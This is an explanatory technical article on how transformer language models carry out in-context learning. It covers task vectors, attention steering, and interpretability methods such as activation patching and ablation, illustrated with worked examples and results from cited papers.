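# Task representations and attention steering in in-context learning

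## Few-shot prompts and the parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. Given the text "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a large model continues with "Yellow". *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) uses this prompt as its opening illustration. "Apple → Red" and "Lime → Green" are demonstrations, "Corn" is the test input, and the whole text is a few-shot prompt. The prompt contains neither the word "colour" nor the fact that corn is yellow. That fact must come from the model's weights, the numbers fixed during training. The demonstrations determine the task. If they were "Apple → Manzana, Lime → Lima", the correct continuation of "Corn →" would be the Spanish word "Maíz".

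Neural networks usually learn a new task through further training, which changes their weights. A few-shot prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the demonstrations have no effect on later prompts that don't include them. The difference between the colour prompt and the Spanish prompt can therefore only lie in the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while it processes the text. Researchers have two main hypotheses, that the activations contain a vector that represents the task, or that the demonstrations change what the model's attention heads read. Both concern specific parts of the transformer, the standard network design for large language models.

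### In-context learning

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named this ability in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3. They described two nested loops. The outer loop is training, during which a model acquires a broad set of skills. The inner loop is in-context learning, which happens within a single pass over one prompt. They deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task in the inner loop or only recognises one from its training.

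Brown and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, which updates a model's weights on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. A few-shot prompt for GPT-3 typically held 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fitted into its window of 2,048 tokens. A one-shot prompt held one demonstration, and a zero-shot prompt held only an instruction in plain language. Later work on the internals of models uses a zero-shot prompt with no instruction, just "Corn →". Brown and colleagues used "in-context learning" to cover instructions as well as examples, whereas *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) defines it more narrowly as performing new tasks from a few input-output examples in the prompt, without parameter updates.

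The arrow is only one possible separator. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output, on separate lines, and break the prompt off right after the last "A:". Either way, a prompt with $N$ demonstrations has the form

$$p = [(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_N, y_N), x_{\text{test}}]$$

where one and the same task links every input $x_k$ to its output $y_k$, and the model has to supply the missing output for $x_{\text{test}}$.

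### From tokens to an answer

A transformer works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A leading space can change how a word is divided. In the models that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, "Ralph" with a space in front is a single token, but without the space it splits into "R" and "alph". Since a model predicts one token at a time, Hendel and colleagues use only tasks with one-token answers, and Todd and colleagues score only the first token of a longer answer.

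The model first looks up an embedding, a fixed list of numbers, for each token. Each layer then updates this list, and the list after a given layer is the token's hidden state, which many papers call the residual stream. The 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers; the full 175-billion-parameter model has 96 layers and hidden states of 12,288 numbers.

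Each layer contains two kinds of component, attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, and both add their output to the hidden state. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, the last token's hidden state after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j} a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the hidden state from the previous layer, $m_\ell$ is the output of the multilayer perceptron in layer $\ell$, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$ in that layer. All of them are vectors of the same length, so they are added element by element. The model applies the same update at all the other tokens.

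The multilayer perceptron works on one token at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. Designs differ in what it takes as input. In Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues' *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the heads of a layer add their outputs first and the perceptron works on the result; *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) gives the same order for GPT- and Llama-style models. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that appears in much of this research, runs the two in parallel, and Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, accordingly compute $m_\ell$ from $h_{\ell-1}$ alone. The sum looks the same in both designs. (It leaves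 out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which modern models apply to the input of each component.)

Because every layer only adds, one can unroll the whole computation, as Meng and colleagues do. With $L$ layers,

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} m_\ell + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{j} a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding. The final hidden state is thus a sum of separate contributions, one for each head and each perceptron. GPT-J has 28 layers of 16 heads, which makes 448 head outputs at every token, and the largest Llama 2 model has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120. This is what makes it meaningful to single out one head, to average its output over many prompts, or to add a vector from one run of the model to a hidden state in another.

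To get an answer, the model multiplies the last token's final hidden state by one more matrix, the unembedding, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For the colour prompt, "Yellow" should have the highest probability.

Whether this description applies to the newest commercial systems must be partly inferred. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, call it the standard architecture of the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, citing published documentation for GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gemini and, for Claude, indirect evidence in Anthropic's research papers. OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

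### Inside one attention head

An attention head moves information between tokens. Take a single head at the last token, in position $n$, and write $h_i$ for the hidden state of the token in position $i$ as the head receives it. The head has four weight matrices of its own, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. With the first three it computes

$$q_n = W_Q h_n, \qquad k_i = W_K h_i, \qquad v_i = W_V h_i$$

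These are the query vector of the last token, and a key vector and a value vector for every token up to and including the last. They are much shorter than the hidden state, 128 numbers instead of 4,096 in the GPT-3 model above. The head then scores each token by how well its key matches the query, and softmax turns the scores into weights that are all positive and add up to one:

$$s_i = \frac{q_n \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{r \le n} e^{s_r}}$$

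Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that length. Finally the head takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, and $W_O$ brings the result back to the length of the hidden state:

$$a = W_O \sum_{i \le n} \alpha_i v_i$$

That vector is the $a_{\ell j}$ of the update equation. (The original transformer design stacked the outputs of all heads and multiplied the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that cutting this matrix into one block per head gives the same result, so nothing is lost by treating the heads as separate terms in a sum.)

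For example, suppose a head at the last arrow could attend to only three tokens, "Red", "Green" and the arrow itself, with scores of 2, 2 and 0. The weights would be about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, and the head's output would be close to an even blend of the value vectors at "Red" and "Green". If the query vector changed so that the scores became 0, 0 and 2, the weights would be about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, and the output would consist mostly of the arrow's value vector, even though no value vector had changed. The output would also change if the weights stayed at 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06 but "Red" had a different value vector.

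This calculation has two halves. Query-key routing, which depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determines how much the head reads from each token. Value content, which depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$, determines what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit. Routing is easier to study because, as *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) notes, anyone can plot a head's attention weights and see where it reads, while the value vector is a dense list of numbers with no obvious meaning.

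Elhage and colleagues found that, in very small models with a single layer of attention heads, a head that makes the model more likely to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This follows from the split between routing and content. Routing lets both "in" and "at" attend to the earlier word "keep", but the content copied from "keep" is the same in both cases, and it makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely.

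In deeper models, routing and value content are still separate within any one head, but they interact across layers. Later heads compute their queries, keys and values from hidden states that include what earlier heads added. An early head's value content can therefore alter a later head's routing.

### Why the last arrow matters

The model produces its answer from the last token, which is an arrow in the colour prompt. The arrow's embedding is the same whether the demonstrations give colours or Spanish words, and whether the test input is "Corn" or "Lemon". The perceptrons alone cannot produce different outputs for these cases, because each works on a single token's hidden state. Only attention moves information between tokens, so with every attention head switched off at the last arrow, the model would give the same answer to all of these prompts. Todd and colleagues therefore search only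 the attention heads for the source of the task.

So the demonstrations can affect the last arrow only through attention, in one step or several. A head at the arrow can read "Red" and "Green" directly. Alternatively, a head at "Corn" can read the demonstrations in an early layer and change Corn's hidden state, which a head at the arrow then reads in a later layer. Each token can read only itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden states of "Apple → Red" are the same whatever the test input is. The last arrow, however, can read both the demonstrations and the test input at every layer, as Hendel and colleagues point out.

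### Directions and subspaces

A hidden state is a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Activation space is the space of all the hidden states a model could have at a given layer. Nobody can picture its 4,096 dimensions, but two are enough to show the basic idea.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, $h = (3, 1)$, a point on graph paper. A direction is an arrow of length one from the origin, such as $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. The distance of the point along $u$ is the dot product of $h$ and $u$, $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6$. Adding $2u$ to $h$ moves the point to $(4.2, 2.6)$ and raises the dot product with $u$ to 4.6. The dot product with the perpendicular direction $(-0.8, 0.6)$ stays at −1.8. So we can change a hidden state along one direction without changing it along a perpendicular one.

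Directions are of interest because many of them seem to carry a meaning. In Beckmann and Queloz's example, the model represents an input that scores high on a "furriness" direction as strongly involving fur. Different cats score high on several such directions at once, so their points lie close together and form a region of activation space. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where the vector from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the vector from "king" to "queen", so adding it to "king" gives a point near "queen".

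*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several things that models don't represent along a straight line, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. A circle lies in a plane, which is a simple case of a subspace. A subspace is the set of all points one can reach by combining a few chosen directions. On graph paper, any line through the origin is a subspace. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a subspace might have only ten.

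A hidden state can hold several kinds of information at once in different subspaces. Two heads that write to subspaces that do not overlap do not interfere with each other, and according to Elhage and colleagues, what a head writes stays in place unless a later layer removes it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) relies on the same idea, that a head can recover information a component wrote many layers earlier.

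Each head also depends on its own subspaces of the hidden state. In the GPT-3 model above, $W_Q$ turns 4,096 numbers into 128, so a head's query depends only on the part of the hidden state that lies in a subspace of at most 128 dimensions. A vector added to the last token's hidden state changes a later head's query only if part of that vector lies in that head's subspace.

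## The two hypotheses and how they are tested

The task-representation hypothesis, the older of the two, is that the model uses the demonstrations to form an internal state that identifies the task, and that this state causes it to do the task on the test input. The hidden state at the last arrow of the colour prompt would then contain something like "give the colour". It would be much the same for "Corn" and "Lemon", and a researcher could copy it into a prompt without demonstrations and get colours there too. The attention-steering hypothesis is that the demonstrations change which tokens the attention heads read, and that the answer depends on the information at those tokens.

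### Locating a task the model already knows

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, started from the way people write documents. A short biography on Wikipedia tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer from the first few sentences which pattern the document follows. Xie and colleagues called such a pattern a latent concept. They argued that a model makes the same inference when it reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", a prompt for which GPT-3 ranks "Polish" highest. In symbols,

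$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

The prediction is an average over all concepts, weighted by each concept's probability given the prompt. Demonstrations quickly concentrate this probability on fewer concepts. Suppose two concepts are equally likely at first, and each demonstration is four times as likely under one as under the other. After three demonstrations the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, and the average is almost identical to the more likely concept's prediction.

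Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction becomes optimal as the number of demonstrations grows, but only in an idealised setting where the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random text generators, and the language model has learned its distribution perfectly. The prompt's concept must also differ from the others by enough to outweigh the prompt's unnatural jumps from one person to the next. When they trained small networks on such synthetic text, transformers learned in context, but so did LSTMs, an older design without attention heads. The theory therefore describes what a network computes without specifying where in the network this happens. The probabilities of the concepts could be stored in one vector, in many places, or nowhere explicitly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) still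 treats in-context learning as inference over latent concepts, and applies the same framework to the practice of adding vectors to a model's hidden states.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, reached a similar view by rewriting prompts. They proposed that demonstrations mostly help the model find a task it has already learned, which they called "task location". Their example was French-to-English translation, scored by overlap with a reference translation. On the larger of two GPT-3 versions, OpenAI's prompt format scored 18.7 with no demonstrations and 27.9 with ten. A prompt with just the labels "French:" and "English:" scored 33.3 with none and 33.4 with ten, so ten demonstrations added almost nothing once the prompt named the languages. A single demonstration lowered that prompt's score to 27.6, apparently because the model took it as part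 of a continuing story.

This evidence is limited. It covers one language pair, the result did not hold on the smaller model (23.5 for the plain labels against 25.1 for OpenAI's format with ten demonstrations), and OpenAI had reported 38.3 with 64 demonstrations. Translation is also a favourable case, since ten sentences are too few to learn French from.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran a broader test in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They took six language models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters and replaced the labels in the demonstrations with random ones from the same set, so that a positive film review might be labelled "negative". Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. It fell more when they took the inputs from an unrelated body of text (3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups) or used random English words as labels (5 to 16 points in models that predict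 the label directly). They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the kind of input, the possible answers and the format. This conclusion fits less well with their finding that GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Random labels break the link between each input and its label, but the prompt still shows what the inputs look like and which labels exist. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, used this to separate two abilities. In task recognition, the model identifies the task from the inputs and the labels as two separate collections, and answers from what it learned in training. A model that did only this would give the same answer however one re-paired the inputs and labels. In task learning, the model picks up a new mapping from the pairs themselves.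 (Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, use a narrower definition, in which recognition means identifying the set of candidate labels.)

Pan and colleagues measured recognition with random labels and learning with abstract labels, such as numbers reassigned to the classes for every prompt. They tested models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points, but neither larger models nor more demonstrations helped much. With abstract labels, accuracy rose with model size and the number of demonstrations, and the largest models with 32 demonstrations scored well above their random-label accuracy. Min and colleagues' finding therefore holds best for small models and few demonstrations.

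Flipped labels put the two abilities in conflict because they are consistently wrong, so the demonstrations define a new task. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped every label but scored the models against the ordinary answers, as in a random-label test. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below chance, which means that it mostly followed the demonstrations. The GPT-3 models' accuracy fell only to about chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that small models ignore flipped labels and that the ability to follow them emerges with scale.

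Newer models don't show such a clear threshold. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, some with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, could learn flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding the text. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, suggest why a small model may fail to follow flipped labels. They gave Qwen3 models of four sizes the same prompts with natural labels ("animal" and "food") and with the two words exchanged. Their measure was the margin, the log-probability of the label that fits the demonstrations minus that of the other label, in nats (one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability). If $R$ is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and $P$ the part that follows the meaning of the words, then

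$$\text{natural margin} = R + P, \qquad \text{flipped margin} = R - P$$

At 0.6 billion parameters, $R$ was 1.07 and $P$ was 1.10, so the flipped margin was −0.03 and the model favoured neither label. The demonstrations had a sizeable effect, but the meaning of the words cancelled it. At 8 billion parameters, $R$ was 3.90 and $P$ was 2.85, and the model followed the flipped labels. On this evidence, both influences are present even in the smallest model, and size shifts the balance between them.

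Labels can also override what the model knows even without a flipped mapping. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models of up to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations, all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was 12% or less, against 51 to 86% with balanced labels. When the demonstrations had mixed nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", the models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu takes this as evidence against the latent-concept account, because an ideal reasoner should treat varied nonsense as uninformative. That inference depends on which concepts one allows, since "answer with one of the words in the answer position" is also a pattern, and plenty of ordinary text follows it.

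None of this behaviour settles what happens inside the model. Recognition fits well with a compact vector that picks out a known task. A mapping such as "complaints are bar, compliments are foo" is a different matter, since it cannot be in the weights. The model must hold it in its activations, either packed into a vector at the last arrow or left at the demonstrations, where later heads can look it up. (Another line of theory describes task learning as a form of gradient descent within a single pass.)

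### Attention steering

A head picks the tokens it reads by the direction of their keys. With the query vector $q = W_Q h_n$ at the last token and the key $k_i = W_K h_i$ of an earlier one, the score depends on

$$q \cdot k_i = q \cdot (W_K h_i) = (W_K^{\top} q) \cdot h_i$$

The vector $r = W_K^{\top} q$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the head attends most to the tokens whose hidden states lie furthest along it. (Layer normalisation and positional information complicate the formula, but the idea is the same.) Changing the query vector therefore changes which region of activation space the head attends to. Suppose two tokens have hidden states $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$. If $r = (1, 0)$, their scores are 3 and 0, and the head puts about 95% of its attention on the first token. If the hidden states stay the same but $r$ changes to $(0, 1)$, the head puts about 95% of its attention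 on the second.

Demonstrations also affect attention in a weaker way, because the tokens they add to the prompt draw attention away from the others. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) distinguishes this effect from attention steering. If the scores of the original tokens stay fixed, the added tokens shrink all the original weights by the same factor, so a token that had twice the weight of another still does. A change in the query vector can alter that ratio. Attention steering in the full sense therefore requires the demonstrations to change the match between queries and keys.

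People sometimes also use "attention steering" to describe tools that raise a model's attention to words a user has marked. Those tools intervene in the model, whereas the hypothesis concerns an unmodified model, in which the demonstrations alone steer attention.

### An exact identity for one head

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, derived an exact expression for what the demonstrations contribute to a head's output. Let $C$ be the positions of the demonstration tokens and $\bar{C}$ all other positions that the head can read. Write $u$ for the head's output before the matrix $W_O$:

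$$u = \sum_{i \in \bar{C}} \alpha_i v_i + \sum_{i \in C} \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{i \in C \cup \bar{C}} e^{s_i}$$

Now mask the demonstrations in this one head and leave the scores and value vectors of the other tokens as they were. The softmax then runs over $\bar{C}$ alone, and the output is

$$u' = \sum_{i \in \bar{C}} \alpha'_i v_i, \qquad \alpha'_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{Z'}, \qquad Z' = \sum_{i \in \bar{C}} e^{s_i}$$

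For every token outside the demonstrations, $\alpha_i = (Z'/Z)\,\alpha'_i$. The first sum in $u$ is therefore $(Z'/Z)\,u'$. With $w = Z'/Z$ for the share of attention left on the other tokens, and $b$ for the second sum, this gives

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

Suppose that $u' = (4, 0)$, that the only demonstration token has the value vector $(0, 2)$, and that it receives a share of 0.75. Then $w = 0.25$, $b = 0.75 \times (0, 2) = (0, 1.5)$, and $u = (1, 0) + (0, 1.5) = (1, 1.5)$. Halving the share is a change of routing. Flipping the value vector is a change of content:

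| Case | Share on the demonstration | Its value vector | $w\,u'$ | $b$ | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.75 | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 1.5) | (1, 1.5) |
| Routing change | 0.375 | (0, 2) | (2.5, 0) | (0, 0.75) | (2.5, 0.75) |
| Content change | 0.75 | (0, −2) | (1, 0) | (0, −1.5) | (1, −1.5) |

A plot of the attention weights would show the routing change but not the content change. In this example, as long as the value vectors stay fixed, changing the attention shares can only move the output along the line between $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, so rerouting alone cannot produce $(1, -1.5)$.

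The identity holds for every input, every attention pattern, and any division of the tokens into two groups, so it cannot be evidence for either hypothesis. It separates quantities that one can then measure. However, the term $b$ depends on both routing and content, because it contains the attention weights as well as the value vectors. Also, $u'$ is not what the head would output on a zero-shot prompt, because the test input's hidden states may already have picked up information from the demonstrations in earlier layers.

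The two terms seem to work together. Xiong and colleagues replayed averaged values on zero-shot prompts as a "task operator". Qwen3-4B scored 0% on five tasks with either $w$ or $b$ alone, but with both it scored 67% on translation and 100% on capitalisation.

### How both hypotheses can hold

Since what one head writes can change what later heads read, a vector that represents something about the task can work by steering attention.

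Gao and Gao traced such a chain in three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The prompts contained up to twelve sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones. In the middle layers, about twenty heads at the label tokens read the preceding sentence and write its class into the label's hidden state, and the class becomes part of the label's key. At the last arrow, other heads write a code for the class of the test sentence. About ninety heads in the upper layers then match this code against the keys and copy the labels whose keys match.

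The link between the code and the later routing is unusually direct in Qwen3-4B. Changing the test sentence to one of the other class lowered the margin by 1.33 nats. Transplanting the outputs of two heads from the changed prompt reproduced 0.53 nats of that drop. When Gao and Gao repeated the transplant with the query vectors of all later layers held at their original values, the effect shrank to 0.04 nats, so the two heads' output acts almost entirely by changing later layers' queries.

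The code represents the class of the test sentence, while the mapping from classes to labels stays at the demonstrations, so the code isn't a task vector in the strict sense. In the other two models, it also comes from many heads instead of two. But the result shows that a vector and attention can both be part of the explanation. The hypotheses still make different predictions about a zero-shot prompt, which has no demonstrations to read. If a transplanted vector makes the model do the task there, it must carry enough information to identify the task by itself, though it may still change how later heads read the test input.

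### What each test can prove

**Probing and clustering.** The simplest test is to collect hidden states from prompts for many tasks and check whether states from the same task form clusters, or whether a small classifier (a probe) can identify the task from the state. Success shows that the information is present, but probes detect correlations, not causes, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. For example, when Liu applied the unembedding matrix to the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B on the dog-and-cat prompts, the correct answer came out ahead nearly 100% of the time in layers 9 to 11. By layer 14 that figure was 0%, so anyone who had probed only the middle layers would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

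In **activation patching**, a researcher runs the model on two prompts and replaces an internal value in one run with the value from the other. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of patching activations from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is" and checking whether "Rome" replaces "Paris". This identifies what accounts for the difference between the prompts, but not what they share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. For in-context learning, researchers usually inject a state from a few-shot prompt into a zero-shot prompt. If the model then does the task, the injected state is sufficient, at least in that setting.

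**Ablation** instead tests whether the model depends on a component. The researcher sets the component's output to zero or to its average and measures the loss. A component can be sufficient to change a behavior even if the behavior doesn't depend on it. In Pythia-1B, Liu found that patching four heads from a prompt with balanced labels restored 88% of the lost performance. Yet zeroing the heads that most directly promoted the wrong label, including the best single head from the patching test, did not reduce the error. Yang and colleagues also note that ablation measures how much a head matters without explaining how it contributes.

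**Attention masking** tests how information travels through the prompt. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked attention between different demonstrations, and between the demonstrations and the test input, while the last token could still attend to everything. Any difference from the intact model must then come from information that passes between these parts of the prompt. With another mask, they let the last token attend to only one demonstration and the test input, which isolates that demonstration's contribution. Masking also increases attention to the remaining tokens, because a head's attention weights add up to one and the share it loses on the blocked tokens goes to the others.

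**Separate patching of queries, keys and values** is the most direct way to tell routing from content. Wang and colleagues record all three in one run and insert any of them into another. In their main design they combine an intact run with a masked run in four ways. Let $F(QK, V)$ be the accuracy on zero-shot prompts after injecting a function vector, the summed output of a few selected heads. The first argument is 1 if the queries and keys come from the intact run and 0 if they come from the masked run, and the second does the same for the values. Then

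$$F(1,0) - F(0,0) \quad \text{and} \quad F(0,1) - F(0,0)$$

are the gains from routing alone and from content alone. If they don't add up to $F(1,1) - F(0,0)$, the two interact.

Gao and Gao used the same kind of patch at the label tokens. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, the value vectors of eight strongly matching heads accounted for 2.16 nats of the change, while the keys had an effect of 0.56 nats in the opposite direction. When they kept the labels but replaced one demonstration's sentence with one of the other class, the keys carried the effect (0.55 nats for the eight heads), and the values had a slight opposite effect. A label token thus stored both the label, which affected what the heads output, and the class of its sentence, which affected where they attended.

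### Pitfalls and controls

An intervention can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, and its behaviour there may be uninformative. Gao and Gao had this problem when they tried to show that 67 heads were enough for the last step of their task. They replaced the output of each remaining head at the last arrow with its average over natural text. The margin fell from 1.13 to −0.79, but it fell about as far when they kept a random set of heads (−0.83) or no heads at all (−0.82). The replacement had disrupted the model too much for the test to distinguish one set of heads from another, so the drop was not evidence against the 67 heads. When they used averages from matching prompts instead, a set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the margin, clearly more than random sets did.

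Ablation can miss a component's role when other components do the same job. In Gao and Gao's tests on Qwen3-4B, disabling any single matching head reduced performance by at most 0.09 nats, but disabling twenty together reduced it by 0.74. Disabling twenty random heads had almost no effect. Later components can also compensate, since they receive a changed hidden state and may contribute more as a result. A null result for one head is therefore weak evidence that the head does nothing.

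A subtler problem is that patching a subspace can make a direction appear to represent the task when the model doesn't normally use it that way. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 1 for task A and −1 for task B, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for both tasks, but later layers would respond if it changed. Patching along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from A, at $(1, 0)$, into B, at $(-1, 0)$, adds $(1, 1)$ to B's state so that it matches A along the diagonal. B's state becomes $(0, 1)$. The change in the second coordinate changes the output, so the diagonal appears to represent the task. One warning sign is that patching the entire hidden state, from $(-1, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, would have no effect.

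For injected vectors, the minimum control is a random vector of the same length. Gao and Gao added a direction that marks whether any label in the prompt has occurred twice. In three of four Qwen3 sizes, this raised the margin by 0.95 to 1.75 nats, while random vectors lowered it by at most 0.2. This control is weak because in thousands of dimensions a random vector is nearly perpendicular to almost any direction the model uses. A vector from a different task is a stricter control.

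Another control is to shuffle the labels, building the vector from demonstrations with the same inputs and outputs but the wrong pairing. This preserves the format and vocabulary but destroys the mapping. For probes, researchers can shuffle the task names before training the classifier, to check that it cannot succeed by memorising. However, the random-label results show that a model can often recognise a familiar task even from shuffled demonstrations. If the vector from shuffled demonstrations works as well as the original, the original may still represent the task, but there is no evidence that it contains a mapping learned from the pairs.

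## Task vectors taken from a single hidden state

In 2023, Hendel and colleagues made the first direct test of the task-representation hypothesis. They started from a distinction in machine learning theory between two kinds of method, and in-context learning could be either kind. Some methods turn their training examples into a fixed set of parameters and then no longer need the examples. A linear classifier, for instance, learns a vector $\theta$ and classifies each new item $x$ by the dot product $\theta \cdot x$. Others, such as nearest-neighbour methods, keep all the examples and look for the most similar one whenever a new item arrives.

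Hendel and colleagues proposed that it works the first way. If $S$ stands for the demonstrations, $x$ for the test input and $T$ for the model, their claim is

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

The early layers carry out $\mathcal{A}$, which compresses the demonstrations into a task vector $\theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$. The later layers carry out $f$, which applies $\theta$ to the test input. The equation holds only if $\theta$ does not depend on $x$ and $f$ uses $S$ only through $\theta$, but an ordinary forward pass of a transformer guarantees neither condition.

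(The name "task vector" is older and also has another meaning. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, used it for the weights of a fine-tuned model minus its weights before fine-tuning. Adding that difference changes the model itself, whereas Hendel and colleagues' vector is a hidden state and leaves the weights alone.)

### Splitting one run into two

In an ordinary run on the colour prompt, information can leak in two ways. The last arrow can read "Corn" in the early layers, so its hidden state may contain something about corn as well as about the task. It can also read the demonstrations in the later layers, and then the answer need not come from $\theta$ at all. Hendel and colleagues closed both leaks by using two separate runs:

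1. Run the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy input, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". Save the last arrow's hidden state after layer $L$ as $\theta$. It cannot contain anything about corn, because "Corn" is not in the prompt.
2. Start a second run on "Corn →" alone. The later layers cannot read the demonstrations, because this prompt has none.
3. When the second run reaches layer $L$, overwrite the arrow's hidden state with $\theta$ and let the remaining layers finish.

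Overwriting the arrow's hidden state also erases any information about "Corn" already stored there, so the later layers must retrieve it again from the "Corn" token to answer "Yellow". If $\theta$ held only the answer for the dummy input, the model would output "Purple".

A simpler way to close the first leak is to keep the real test input in the prompt and block the arrow's attention to it. Hendel and colleagues also tried this, but it performed poorly.

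The blog post *Task vectors & analogy making in LLMs* repeats the procedure on a single case with Llama 2. Given just "France ->", the model continued with "Italy". Given "Egypt -> Cairo, Norway -> Oslo, Estonia ->", it correctly answered "Tallinn". Patching the last token's hidden state at layer 14 from this second run into the same layer of the "France ->" run changed the model's answer to "Paris". The hidden state carried over the task of naming the capital, but not the answer "Tallinn".

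### How much accuracy the vector preserves

Hendel and colleagues tested seven models on 18 tasks with one-token answers. The tasks covered simple operations on letters and lists, translation of single words, grammatical changes such as singular to plural, and factual knowledge such as capital cities. The models were LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B, GPT-J, and Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B. Hendel and colleagues chose the layer $L$ for each model using a separate development set.

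The injected vector preserved around 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary few-shot prompts. With neither demonstrations nor a vector, the models reached only 10 to 20%. The individual tasks vary a good deal, as some of the scores for LLaMA 13B show:

| Task | No demonstrations | Injected vector | Few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item of a list | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Next letter | 31% | 100% | 94% |
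| Previous letter | 5% | 34% | 50% |
| Lowercase to uppercase | 0% | 94% | 100% |
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Present tense to gerund | 0% | 96% | 96% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |

The gerund result is strong evidence, because the model never produced a gerund without demonstrations and almost always produced one with the vector. The first-item result is much weaker evidence, since the model mostly repeated the first item anyway. The average also hides some poor results in smaller models. On English-to-Spanish translation, Pythia 2.8B scored 76% with demonstrations but only 26% with the vector.

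A model could have learned all 18 tasks during training, so the experiment shows that a single hidden state can identify a familiar task, but not that it can encode a new mapping.

Accuracy is a coarse measure as well. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, point out that a good vector should reproduce the probabilities of a few-shot prompt as well as its top answer. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over test inputs:

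$$D = \sum_{c} P_{\text{few-shot}}(c)\, \ln \frac{P_{\text{few-shot}}(c)}{P_{\text{vector}}(c)}$$

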